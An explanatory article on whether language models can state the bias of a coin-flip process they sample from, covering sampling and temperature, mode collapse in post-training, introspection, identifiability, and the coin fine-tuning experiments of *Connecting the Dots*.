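# Can language models state the bias of a process they sample from?

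## What it means to sample from a process and to describe it

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A user can ask a chatbot, which runs on a language model, to flip a coin or to say how often the coin lands heads. These are different tasks, and a model that has learned to print "heads" 80% of the time for a certain coin may not answer "80%" when asked about the coin's bias. Researchers have used coins, cities, mathematical functions and opinion polls to study whether a model that can do one task can also do the other. The coin is the easiest case to check, because a single number describes it completely.

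*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical reason to care: a person who sees a model reason correctly about a distribution may trust it to sample from that distribution, and the samples may be badly off. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) gives another. Training can leave information in a model that no single training document contains. If the model can put that information into words, developers can't keep it out just by deleting the sentences that state it from the training data.

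### From a prompt to a flip

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities, making each token's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. Neither step is random. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, defines a language model as a pair consisting of the next-token probabilities and a sampling function, which takes those probabilities and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns one token. If heads has probability 0.51 and tails 0.49, the function can return heads when the random number is below 0.51 and tails otherwise. The program appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one.

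The sampling function strongly affects how close the model's output is to a fair coin. Greedy sampling ignores the random number and always returns the most probable token, so the model that gives heads a probability of 0.51 prints heads every time. Simmons measured the gap with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For a coin, this is the difference between the two probabilities of heads. The distance from a fair coin was 0.5 with greedy sampling and about 0.01 with draws in proportion to the two probabilities.

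Temperature is a number T that divides all the logits before the softmax. Suppose the network gives heads a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. At T = 2, the odds shrink to 2 to 1 and heads comes up 67% of the time. At T = 0.5, they grow to 16 to 1, or 94%, and as T approaches zero, the process approaches greedy sampling. The draws follow the network's own probabilities only at T = 1.

A higher temperature can therefore make a lopsided distribution more even, within limits. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, one answer per call. It answered A in all 200 calls. The logits for A and B were more than 14 apart. With a gap of 14, a 70/30 split would require a temperature near 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.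 At 2, B would still appear only about once in 1,100 draws.

To measure the probability that a model gives to heads, we have to decide which spellings to count and whether to draw each flip separately. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, add up the probabilities of "red", "Red" and the versions with a leading space, because they all mean the same outcome. Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, distinguish between drawing each item separately from the same fixed prompt and drawing items in a running list, where each item depends on the ones before it. The difference is large. When Jang and colleagues asked for 20 fair flips in one reply, GPT-4o alternated heads and tails in practically the same order every time, so its list was closer to a description of a fair coin than to 20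 flips of one.

Written reasoning also complicates the measurement. If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the token probabilities for its answer are conditional on that reasoning, as Xiao and colleagues point out. A model that has just written "so I will go with heads" gives heads a probability near 1, even if it would choose tails on another run. The experimenter therefore has to run the prompt many times and count the answers.

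### Fine-tuning and mode collapse

Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, adjusting the network's weights (its internal numbers) to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. Fine-tuning trains the same network further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as coin flips. If 80% of the flips are heads, the usual training loss is lowest when the model gives heads a probability of 0.8, so in principle this training favours the right rate.

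Chat models also go through post-training, which makes them helpful and safe. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), it combines fine-tuning on curated demonstrations with a stage that uses preferences between answers, either directly or through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model's responses are scored and training raises the average score. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses the term mode collapse for a common result, in which the model settles on a few high-scoring responses and suppresses others that are equally valid.

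To see why, suppose a model prints the result of a coin flip, with heads earning a reward a, tails earning a reward b, and heads printed with probability q. The average reward is qa + (1 − q)b, which is linear in q. If a exceeds b by any amount, the best policy is to always print heads. If the rewards are equal, every q does equally well, so the reward does not keep q at one half. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that collapse follows from the objective itself and so persists even under careful tuning.

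Reward can't fully explain the loss, though, because part of it came before any reward was used. Jang and colleagues followed OLMo-2, a model whose developers released a checkpoint from each stage, and measured how far its draws fell from five target distributions. The average distance was 0.236 before post-training, 0.321 after fine-tuning on demonstrations, 0.411 after preference optimisation and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. The distance also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B, which was trained on demonstrations but not with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

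Mode collapse does not always happen. On a 70/30 target, the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B missed by 0.02 while its base version missed by 0.15, although the post-trained model did much worse than the base on a fair coin. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can also be too diverse, depending on the model and the dataset, and that additional fine-tuning can bring them closer to the target whether they start out too narrow or too diverse. It seems best to treat mode collapse as a strong tendency of chat models and to measure it in each experiment.

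### Three probabilities for one coin

A Bernoulli process is a series of independent trials with two possible outcomes and the same probability of success in every trial. A coin is the standard example, and its only parameter is the chance of heads. Three different numbers can claim to be that chance once a model is involved:

- p, the true probability: the coin's actual chance of landing heads.
- q, the learned probability: the probability that the model gives to heads when it produces a flip, at temperature 1.
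- s, the stated probability: the value that the model gives when someone asks for the coin's chance of heads.

The error in a statement about the coin splits into two parts, because s − p = (s − q) + (q − p). Taking absolute values gives

|s − p| ≤ |s − q| + |q − p|.

The term |q − p| measures how far the model's flip rate is from the coin's true rate, which is a learning error, and |s − q| measures how far the rate it states is from the rate at which it flips, which is a reporting error. Either error can make the stated rate wrong. If p = 0.8 and s = 0.93, the model may have learned 0.93 and reported it accurately, or learned 0.8 and misreported it, and we can't tell which from s alone.

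The inequality also allows the two errors to cancel. If p = 0.8, q = 0.93 and s = 0.8, the learning error is 0.13 and the reporting gap is 0.13 in the opposite direction. The statement is then correct about the coin but false about the model, which prints heads 93% of the time. This value of q is plausible, since the models in *Connecting the Dots* gave heads a probability above 0.9 after fine-tuning on coins with p = 0.8.

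Such a model might answer 0.8 because training stored the coin's rate separately from the tendency to print heads, or because 0.8 is a common answer to questions about biased coins. Testing a single coin can't distinguish these explanations. With many coins of different p, the experimenter can see whether s varies with p, varies with q, or stays constant.

Sampling and describing can each go well or badly, so there are four cases. Two cells in the table below use measurements by Jang and colleagues, who told several models that a coin was fair and asked each for single flips and then for lists of 20 flips.

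| | Describes well | Describes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Samples well | Gemini 3 Flash: single flips within 0.055 of even, lists split exactly in half | A hypothetical model that prints heads 80% of the time for an 80% coin and calls the coin fair |
| Samples badly | Claude Sonnet 4.5: the same side on every single flip, lists within 0.05 of an even split | GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning on an 80% coin in *Connecting the Dots*: heads over 90% of the time, low scores when asked for the value |

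Researchers call the lower left cell the knowledge-sampling gap. A question about a coin's bias has one right answer, so a model can correctly put all its probability on that answer. To simulate a flip, however, the model must spread its probability across both outcomes in proportion to the bias. Post-training that favours a single best response should therefore help s and hurt q.

A model whose q equals p is a calibrated sampler. "Calibration" more often refers to confidence: a model that is 80% confident in each of its answers should be right 80% of the time. Lovering and colleagues distinguish that meaning from their own, which concerns whether output probabilities match the odds in the text. In their example, a bag holds 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7% when the correct figure was about 50%. A model can have calibrated confidence without being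 a calibrated sampler. If it always predicts heads with 80% confidence for a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its samples are heads every time instead of 80% of the time.

### What a description can be about

"This coin lands heads 80% of the time" is a claim about something outside the model, and "I print heads 93% of the time" is about the model's output distribution. A model might also output a claim about the computation that produces its outputs, for example that its heads logit exceeds its tails logit by 2.6 because fine-tuning strengthened a particular connection.

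Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, give a formal version of the last two. Let θ be the network's weights, x the text so far, and π(a|x) the probability that the model continues x with the token a. They call π the policy. (Their own letter for the text is s, which would clash with the stated probability.) For some function f, a model has policy introspection if it can accurately compute

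f(π(a|x), x),

and mechanistic introspection if it can accurately compute

f(θ, π(a|x), x).

For the coin, let f return the probability of heads after the prompt x, which is q. A model that states q correctly passes the policy test for this f. The definition requires the model to answer without written reasoning, since otherwise it could write out some flips and count them, as any outside observer could.

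Naphade and colleagues define two kinds of mechanistic introspection. The first concerns activations, the temporary values that the network computes while it processes a particular text. An example is identifying which internal signal pushed this flip toward heads. The second concerns the weights, which stay the same from prompt to prompt. An example is predicting how q would change if someone altered a given connection. Their experiments test neither kind and cover only the policy.

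Two networks with quite different weights can have exactly the same policy, so an experimenter can check a claim about q by counting flips but has to look inside the network to confirm a claim about θ. "Mechanistic self-description" means a model's own statement of the parameter or procedure that generates its outputs. It is broader than mechanistic introspection in this sense because it includes statements about q, which is a parameter of the policy.

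Neither formula includes the coin's bias, p. It is a fact about the world, and a model can state it correctly without introspection. This is a problem for experiments on well-trained models. If the model's q equals p, the answer "0.8" is true of both the coin and the model, and nobody can tell which one the model is describing. A model that learned the coin badly is more informative, provided that the experimenter has measured q.

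### How precise the answer is, and how the bias got in

An answer can report that a bias exists, which way it leans, or how large it is. *Connecting the Dots* tested all three, with questions such as whether a coin is fair or biased, whether it is more or less likely to land heads, and what its probability of heads is. A model that calls every coin biased gets all the biased coins right, so for the first question the paper compares how often the model calls biased coins biased with how often it calls fair coins biased.

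Estimating the value of a bias also takes far more evidence than finding its direction. Five flips are enough to tell an 80% coin from a 20% coin with an error rate under 6%. Telling an 80% coin from a 70% coin with an error rate under 10% takes 122 flips, by the calculation in *Connecting the Dots*. Only the value can show whether a statement describes the coin or the model. If p = 0.8 for the coin and q = 0.93 for the model, "biased toward heads" is true of both.

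How the model received the bias also matters. If an instruction gives it, for example by saying that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, stating p is close to copying, and the open question is whether q follows p. This makes the results in the "describes well" column of the table above somewhat less impressive, because those models were given the answer.

A prompt can instead contain a run of past flips. The model then has to estimate p from them, which it can in principle do by counting, as a person would.

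A model can also get information about the bias from its weights, when developers fine-tune it on thousands of separate flips and later ask about the coin in a prompt that contains none of them. Using information from training in this way, without evidence in the prompt or written reasoning steps, is called out-of-context reasoning. Because the model has no flips to copy or count, an answer that tracks the coin's bias must come from what training changed in the weights.

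## What theory says about sampling without describing

Fine-tuning moves a model's weights in whatever direction lowers the training loss, so the loss determines what a model should learn from coin flips. Developers usually train language models on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives heads a probability q therefore pays −log q when the flip is heads and −log(1 − q) when it is tails. If the coin's true probability is p, the average loss per flip is

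L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The derivative of the loss, −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p, and the second derivative is positive everywhere, so the loss is lowest at q = p. For p = 0.8, with natural logarithms, the loss is 0.500 at q = 0.8, 0.590 at q = 0.93 and 0.693 at q = 0.5. At q = 0.97 it is 0.726, so a large overshoot gives a higher loss than treating the coin as fair.

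Training reaches this point without being given the number 0.8. Let p be the coin's probability of heads, q the model's probability of heads, and z the heads logit minus the tails logit. A flip of heads pushes z up in proportion to 1 − q, and a flip of tails pushes it down in proportion to q. The average push is p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q, or p − q. If a model gives heads 0.93 on an 80% coin, four flips in five push z up by 0.07 and one in five pushes it down by 0.93, for an average of −0.13. The average push is zero when q is 0.8.

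A real network may not be able to represent all the true probabilities in its training data, so the minimum loss can be out of reach. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) replaces the requirement of minimum loss with a weaker condition. It shows that a model's predictions are close to calibrated if and only if no smooth adjustment of them would lower the loss by much. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) proves a similar equivalence for language models, using adjustments that multiply the probabilities by chosen factors and rescale them. For a coin, such an adjustment adds a constant to z. A model at 0.93 on an 80% coin could lower its loss by subtracting 1.2 from z, so theory predicts that good training would remove the error. The models in *Connecting the Dots* overshot anyway, and the paper offers only conjectures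 about why.

### What the loss leaves open

The loss adds up errors only on the training prompts. In *Connecting the Dots*, those prompts never include a reflection question, which asks directly for the hidden value. Suppose two models give heads the same probability on every training prompt, but when asked for the coin's chance of heads, one answers 80% and the other 50%. Their training losses are identical. If fine-tuning tends to produce the model with the right answer, the reason must be the network it started from and how gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of the weights) changes that network.

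A physical coin is a sampler that can't describe itself. It can land heads 80% of the time because of its shape, without anything in it representing the number 0.8. A fine-tuned model could be almost as simple. Suppose it starts with equal logits for heads and tails, and training adds 1.386 (the natural logarithm of 4) to the heads logit whenever the prompt names a coin called KLS. The odds of heads become 4 to 1 and q becomes 0.8, which is the best possible result on that prompt.

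This shift doesn't help the network answer a question about the coin's bias, because the possible answers are now numerals such as "0.5" and "0.8", and a higher score for "H" doesn't make any of them more likely. To report the bias, the network would have to convert 1.386 into a probability and then raise the score of the matching numeral. Training on flips requires neither step. But this argument only proves that a fixed output shift is enough to sample flips at the right rate. To conclude that a fine-tuned model can't describe its coin, we'd also have to assume that gradient descent finds this solution and doesn't connect it to what the network already knows about coins.

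The variety of the prompts is one argument for the opposite conclusion. *Connecting the Dots* used 15 prompt formats for each of four coins. One format prints H or T, another prints "success" or "fail" for a bet on the flip, and another prints "Yes" or "No" for whether the coin landed tails. A higher score for "H" helps only with formats that print H. Learning a separate shift for every combination of coin and format would require 60 shifts, while sharing one representation of each coin's bias across formats would require four representations, plus a way for each format to use them.

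The shared representation also receives gradient from all 1,500 of a coin's examples in the dataset, while each separate shift receives it from only the 100 in its own format. The shared representation should therefore grow faster and leave less error for the separate shifts to correct.

A chat model can also discuss an 80% coin before fine-tuning, and can write a program that simulates one, so it presumably has some internal representation of such a coin. If fine-tuning only has to connect the name KLS to that representation, the model needs almost no additional learning to state the bias. Wang, Engels and colleagues propose a hypothesis of this kind for other tasks in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), where fine-tuning often amounted to adding a nearly constant vector inside the network. So a model that learns a constant shift may still be able to describe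 the bias, if the shift happens early enough in the network for the question-answering parts to use it.

This argument assumes that the model uses the same representation for both the flips and the answers, and that this representation is fine enough to separate 70% from 80%. Simplicity adds little support, because saving 56 numbers is negligible in a network with billions of weights. The argument depends mainly on the shared representation being learned faster.

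A mixture of the two mechanisms seems at least as plausible as either one alone. Training might attach a shared "favours heads" representation to the coin and then use separate shifts to set the exact rate in each format. Such a model could identify which side the coin favours and bet sensibly on it, but its estimate of the size of the bias would be little better than a guess.

### Counting flips in a prompt

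When the flips are in the prompt, the model can't rely on a fixed shift, because q has to change with the evidence. A running count is enough. Laplace's rule estimates the chance of heads after h heads in n flips as

(h + 1)/(n + 2),

which gives 8/12, or 0.667, after 7 heads in 10. The rule follows from treating every bias as equally likely before the first flip. After the ten flips, a bias θ has a weight proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³, and the weighted average of θ is 8/12. But a network can apply the rule without representing this range of possible biases. It only has to count, add and divide.

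Pólya's urn does the same thing with coloured balls. You start with one red ball for heads and one blue ball for tails, then repeatedly draw a ball at random, record its colour, and put it back with another ball of the same colour. After 7 reds and 3 blues, 8 of the 12 balls are red. The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, the same as the chance of two heads from a coin whose bias someone chose uniformly between 0 and 1. The urn and the coin give the same probability to every sequence of any length, even though the urn has no fixed bias.

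De Finetti's theorem explains the match. A sequence of flips is exchangeable if reordering the flips never changes the probability of the sequence, so HHT is as likely as THH. According to the theorem, any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone first drew a bias from some distribution and then repeatedly flipped a coin with that bias. This description fits whether or not the process that produced the flips contains a bias.

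Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, use the theorem to do without the hidden parameter. The probabilities for the next flip are enough to define a complete Bayesian model, and the bias is the long-run share of heads in the infinite sequence. An experimenter can recover it by letting the model continue the ten flips for thousands more, recording the share of heads, and repeating this many times. For a model that follows Laplace's rule, the shares would centre on 0.667 with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The bias is implicit in such a model, but recovering it this way takes far more flips than a model can write when it has to answer immediately.

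The method works only if the model's predictions are exchangeable, meaning that reordering a sequence of flips doesn't change its probability. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) states this condition for the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and Ye and Namkoong note that transformers that track the position of each token don't meet it automatically. The alternating lists that Jang and colleagues got from GPT-4o clearly violate it, since HTHT is common and HHTT is practically absent, though both have two heads. Such a model's flips may not correspond to a coin with any single bias.

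If a model predicts exchangeable flips perfectly, though, it must carry information about the bias. In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) proved that the internal vector from which such a model computes its next prediction is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it keeps all the information about the bias that the flips contain. For a prompt of known length, that information is the number of heads. They then trained small transformers on several kinds of random sequence, including coin flips, and trained a probe, a second and very simple model, to read the internal vectors. The probe recovered the average of the flips, even when the test coins came from a different distribution of biases than the training coins.

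This result is good evidence that a sampler can contain the information needed for a description, but weaker evidence that it can give one. The researchers trained the probe on internal vectors paired with the correct values, and training on flips gives the language model no such pairs. The model would need its own connection from the vector to the right words.

A model could also answer by sampling from itself. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people estimate probabilities in roughly this way, recalling or imagining a few cases and counting them without representing probabilities. Their model adds β imaginary cases to each outcome before taking the ratio, which pulls estimates toward one half. With β = 1, which is Laplace's rule, a sampler with q = 0.8 that drew ten flips would state 0.75 on average. A stated probability can therefore depend entirely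 on q and still differ from it, so a gap between the two is not necessarily a failure of self-knowledge.

### What flips can reveal

Both sides of this debate assume that the flips determine the bias. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if different values of it always produce different distributions of data. Whether a coin's parameters are identifiable depends on how the experimenter collects the flips.

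Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of coins that land heads 70% of the time and coins that land heads 90% of the time. Someone draws a coin, flips it once, puts it back and repeats. Heads comes up 80% of the time, and no number of flips can distinguish the bag from a single 80% coin. If the person flips each coin twice before putting it back, the results differ slightly from those of the single coin.

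| | Two heads | One of each | Two tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 80% coin | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Even mixture of 70% and 90% coins | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The mixture gives two heads with probability (0.49 + 0.81)/2 = 0.65. The extra 0.01 is the variance of the bias across the coins in the bag. By a normal approximation, telling the two cases apart with a 10% error rate would take about 1,800 pairs.

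*Optimal transport based theory for latent structured models* (2026) treats the distribution of hidden parameters itself as something to estimate, using several sequences that each have their own parameter. A training set with one flip per document has no such sequences. If a model trained on it outputs "KLS is an 80% coin", the 80% comes from the flips, but the idea that KLS is one coin with a constant bias is an assumption. It is a sensible assumption for something called a coin, but the flips can't confirm it.

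The same problem applies to any claim about how a process works. Vitányi and Chater (2017), in *Identification of Probabilities*, point out that infinitely many programs can produce the same distribution and that no method that learns only the probabilities can tell them apart. For a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, one program might check whether a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.8, and another might pick one of five cards, four of them marked "heads". A model that has seen only the flips could state the bias correctly and still have no evidence about which mechanism produced them.

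Vitányi and Chater's main result is more encouraging. It concerns a learner who watches endless flips of a coin and guesses its exact bias after each one. If the learner always guesses the share of heads so far, its guesses get arbitrarily close to the true bias but keep changing. They prove that a different method will, with probability 1, eventually settle on the exact bias and never change its guess again. The flips must be independent, and the true distribution must belong to a suitable collection of computable distributions, for example one whose members a program can list. The learner repeatedly chooses the earliest candidate on the list that fits the data well enough, but it can never be sure that its current guess is final.

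Training on flips nudges the model's probability of heads, q, toward the coin's true probability, p, which is more like tracking the share of heads than choosing from a list of candidates. Stating a bias is closer to choosing a candidate, because the answer has to be a numeral and people usually give round ones. If p = 0.8, a model with q = 0.78 might say "80%" and be exactly right.

### How many flips separate 0.7 from 0.8

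Identifiability concerns what a learner could determine from unlimited data. Suppose instead that the learner sees only n flips of a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be 70% or 80%, and chooses 80% if the number of heads reaches some threshold. The number of heads has a mean of 0.7n and a standard deviation of √(0.21n), or about 0.458√n, for the 70% coin, and a mean of 0.8n and a standard deviation of 0.4√n for the 80% coin.

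The averages are 0.1n apart. For an error rate of 10% on each side, the threshold must lie 1.28 standard deviations from both averages, so

0.1n = 1.28 × (0.458 + 0.4) × √n,

which gives n ≈ 121. For an error rate of 5%, 1.64 replaces 1.28 and n comes to about 199. *Connecting the Dots* computed the exact binomial probabilities and got 122 flips for an error below 10% and 200 for an error below 5%. With 122 flips, the best rule is to choose 80% when at least 92 are heads.

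These minimums assume an ideal learner that uses every flip. The number of flips needed grows with the inverse square of the difference between the coins, so telling an 80% coin from a 79% coin with a 10% error rate takes about 10,700 flips. *Connecting the Dots* uses 1,500 examples per coin, which is plenty for telling 0.7 from 0.8. A learner that kept the 15 formats separate would have only 100 examples per format, and 100 random flips leave an error rate of about 12%. Choosing correctly between 0.7 and 0.8 would therefore be some evidence that the model had combined information across formats, although the minimum for a 10% error rate isn't far above 100.

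### From a description to a flip

A model that can state a coin's bias may still be unable to sample with that bias. To simulate a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the model must make the heads logit exceed the tails logit by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.847. Training the model to describe the coin correctly raises the probability of the numeral "0.7" but doesn't directly reward the correct difference in logits. Similarly, training it on flips doesn't directly reward the correct numeral.

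Flipping also requires much more precision than stating the bias. If "0.7" leads the only other likely answer by 5 logits, an error that reduces the lead by 1 logit lowers its probability from 99.3% to 98.2%, which almost nobody would notice. An error of the same size in the gap between heads and tails can raise the chance of heads from 70% to 86%.

The model may also treat a request for a flip as a request for a prediction. Zhu and colleagues discuss experiments in which one of two responses is correct on 70% of trials. Always choosing that response is right 70% of the time, while choosing it on a random 70% of trials is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). People still often choose it on about 70% of trials. If the coin favors heads, a model trained to give the most likely correct answer does better by saying "heads" every time, but those answers don't simulate the coin's flips.

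The network also cannot make up for this by generating its own randomness, because only the sampling function is random. The network's knowledge of the bias can affect a single-token flip only through the logits, which are the same every time it processes the same prompt. If the logits put nearly all the probability on one side, as GPT-4o's apparently did on the 70/30 target, sampling again will almost always give the same side.

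## Models fine-tuned on coin flips

*Connecting the Dots* contains the best-known test of whether training on a coin's flips teaches a model to describe the coin. The test used 24 fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 and 8 of GPT-4, all from versions OpenAI released in 2023, which are now several generations old. Nobody appears to have published an exact repeat on a model from 2025 or 2026, although one later experiment comes close.

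### One flip per document

Each run used four coins with the meaningless names KLS, MPQ, PKR and SQM. Two were fair, one favoured heads, and one favoured tails by the same amount. The biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time in half the runs and 80% in the other half. The researchers changed which name went with which coin from run to run, because a model might already associate certain letters with heads.

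Each training document contained one coin flip. The prompt was a few lines of Python that imported a coin from a fictional package, casino_backend.coins, and printed either the flip or something that depended on it. The model was trained to produce the code's output. There were 15 formats, four coins and two outcomes, which made 120 different documents, and the number of copies of each one set the bias. For an 80% coin, every format had four copies of the common outcome for each copy of the rare one. Each model trained on all 6,000 documents four times.

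Owain Evans, who came up with the experimental method, discussed the task in a 2024 interview, *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. He pointed out that a single document is almost uninformative, since it shows only that a certain coin came up heads, and estimated that it takes 50 or 100 flips to tell two levels of bias apart. (The exact minimum for 0.7 against 0.8 is 122, at a 10% error rate.) He thought people would find this hard, and that someone who saw one flip a day for a hundred days probably couldn't say whether the coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time.

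### Six questions about each coin

After training, the researchers asked each model six kinds of question that had not appeared in the training data. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

| Test | What the model had to do | Score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or 0.8 | Choose whether 100 flips more likely gave 70 heads or 80 heads | Average probability of the right answer | 0.5 |
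| Free-form | Write a Python class for the coin, including its chance of heads | Share of 100 sampled programs within 0.1 of the true value | The same share, averaged over all pairings of coins and target values |
| More or less likely | Choose whether the coin is more or less likely to land heads | Average probability of the right answer | 0.5 |
| Bet | Bet 25 or 75 on heads so as to maximise expected winnings | Average probability of the right bet | 0.5 |
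| Reversal | Pick the best of the four coins for getting heads | Average probability of the right coin | 0.25 |
| Is it biased | Choose whether the coin is fair or biased | Probability of "biased" for the biased coins | Probability of "biased" for the fair coins |

The first two tests are the reflection questions, which ask for the value of the bias. The next three require only its direction. In the betting game, for example, a player wins the amount of the bet on heads and loses it on tails. With a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, a bet of 75 wins 45 on average and a bet of 25 wins 15. With a 20% coin, the same bets lose 45 and 15. A player who knows which side the coin favours can therefore always choose the better bet. The researchers asked about both heads and tails and tested both biased coins, so a model with a general preference for heads or for large bets would not score higher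 because of it.

GPT-3.5 scored above the baseline on the direction tests but failed to tell biased coins from fair ones. GPT-4 did very well on both. On the two reflection tests, both models scored low, though above the baseline, and GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5.

GPT-3.5's results are odd because a person who understood that a coin was more likely to land heads would also know that it was biased. GPT-3.5 may have had something weaker than a belief about the coin, perhaps an association between the coin's name and one of its sides that could influence some answers but not others. The association must have affected more than the output tokens for flips, since the model answered these questions with option letters or with 25 and 75.

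The comparison with GPT-4 also helps to separate learning a coin's bias from reporting it. On held-out examples of the training task, GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 at giving the right probabilities, so its better answers about direction and fairness must have come from something other than more accurate flips. *Connecting the Dots* suggests that general reasoning skill is part of the reason. The researchers chose the training settings using only GPT-3.5, so Evans said in the interview that the results probably understate the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. He also said that neither model's abilities were very impressive and that future models might not be much better at this specific task.

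### Seventy heads or eighty

The results of the 0.7-or-0.8 test support two different readings. Every model preferred 0.8, including the ones trained on 70% coins. If we count the preferred option as the model's answer, every model trained on 70% coins was wrong and every model trained on 80% coins was right, which is what we'd see from models that always answer 0.8.

But the models trained on 0.8 preferred that answer more strongly. From the strength of the preference alone, the researchers could tell which coins a model had trained on for 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. This is very unlikely to be luck. If the preferences had nothing to do with training, even the best cut-off chosen after seeing the results would separate the two groups of four GPT-4 models in the right direction only once in 70 tries. For GPT-3.5, it would make two or fewer errors less than once in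 7,000 tries.

So fine-tuning did leave the models with some information about the size of the bias that a question could elicit. It's less clear that the models could state the size, because the classification requires comparing a set of models, and a user has only one model and one answer. If that model gives "80 heads" a probability of 0.6, the user can't tell whether this is high or low for a model of its kind.

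There is also a problem with the question. It asks which of two counts is more likely, 70 heads or 80 heads in 100 flips, and the answer for a coin with bias θ depends on the ratio

P(80 heads)/P(70 heads) = [C(100, 80)/C(100, 70)] × (θ/(1 − θ))¹⁰,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to arrange k heads among 100 flips. The ratio equals 1 when θ is about 0.749. Above that value, 80 heads is the right answer.

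The models trained on 70% coins had learned to give the favoured side a probability of about 0.82. For a coin with that bias, 80 heads is about 70 times as likely as 70 heads. A model with perfect access to its own flip rate, which treated that rate as the coin's, would therefore choose 80 heads whether it had trained on 0.7 or 0.8. If its answers followed the likelihoods, it would give the option scored as correct a probability of about 0.01 after training on 0.7 and almost exactly 1 after training on 0.8. Its average score would be 0.51, compared with a baseline of 0.5. This is practically the same score as a model that always answers 0.8 would get, so low scores on this test are not evidence that models can't report what they have learned.

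### The coins that the models learned

The researchers expected the models to match the true probabilities, because doing so minimizes the training loss. But the learned probability, averaged over all the training formats, was far too extreme.

| True probability (p) | Learned probability (q) | Loss at q | Lowest possible loss | Loss at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.653 | 0.611 | 0.693 |
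| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.726 | 0.500 | 0.693 |

The losses are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For the 80% coin, the calculation at q = 0.97 is

−0.8 × ln 0.97 − 0.2 × ln 0.03 = 0.024 + 0.701 ≈ 0.726.

Nearly all of this 0.726 loss comes from the one flip in five that lands on the rare side, to which the model gives a probability of only 3%. The fine-tuned model had a higher loss than one that always gives even odds, even though training is meant to minimise that loss. Averaging over formats can't explain this, because the loss curve bends upward. If q varied around 0.97 from format to format, the average loss would be even higher than 0.726. The models did better on the 70% coin, where they got about half of the possible improvement over even odds despite overshooting the true probability by 0.12.

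Ordinary overfitting is a poor explanation for q ending above 0.8. A model overfits when it memorises the answers to particular training examples, but here each prompt appeared about 100 times, with both answers, and nothing in the prompt indicated which one would come next. Going through the data four times repeats the same 80/20 split, so the best q is still 0.8. Random variation in training doesn't explain this well either. If training adjusts a single logit difference, large and noisy steps make q jump around, but its long-run average is still p. Some models should then have ended below 0.8, but all of them ended above 0.9.

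*Connecting the Dots* offers two guesses about the exaggerated bias of the coins. One is that it has the same cause as mode collapse in chat models. The other is that OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which the researchers could use but not inspect, includes an undisclosed step that helps with typical tasks but has this side effect on coins.

A single hidden temperature, the simplest version of the second guess, doesn't fit the results for both coins. The models learned 97% for the 80% coin, which raises the odds from 4 to 1 to about 32 to 1, as a temperature of 0.40 would. The same temperature would turn the 70% coin into an 89% coin, but the models learned 82%, which corresponds to less sharpening, at a temperature of 0.56.

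Newer results count somewhat against the first guess, at least as a general rule about language models. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports fine-tuning 12 models from four families on prompts for samples from mathematical distributions. One of its two methods used sampled answers as training targets, much like the coin flips. With this method, the models' samples matched the target distributions substantially better, even for kinds of distribution that were not in the training data. But the training was meant to improve sampling as a general skill, not to teach models to discover a hidden bias from single flips.

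Whatever its cause, the overshoot undermines the experiment as a test of whether a model that flips at the right rate can state that rate, because none of these models flipped the biased coins at the right rate.

The paper tried to work around this problem by rescoring the reflection tests, with the learned values 0.03, 0.17, 0.5, 0.82 and 0.97 as the correct answers instead of the true values 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. If the models had been describing their own tendencies, the scores should have risen. The multiple-choice score didn't change. On the free-form test, GPT-4's score rose and GPT-3.5's fell, and the paper calls the results inconclusive.

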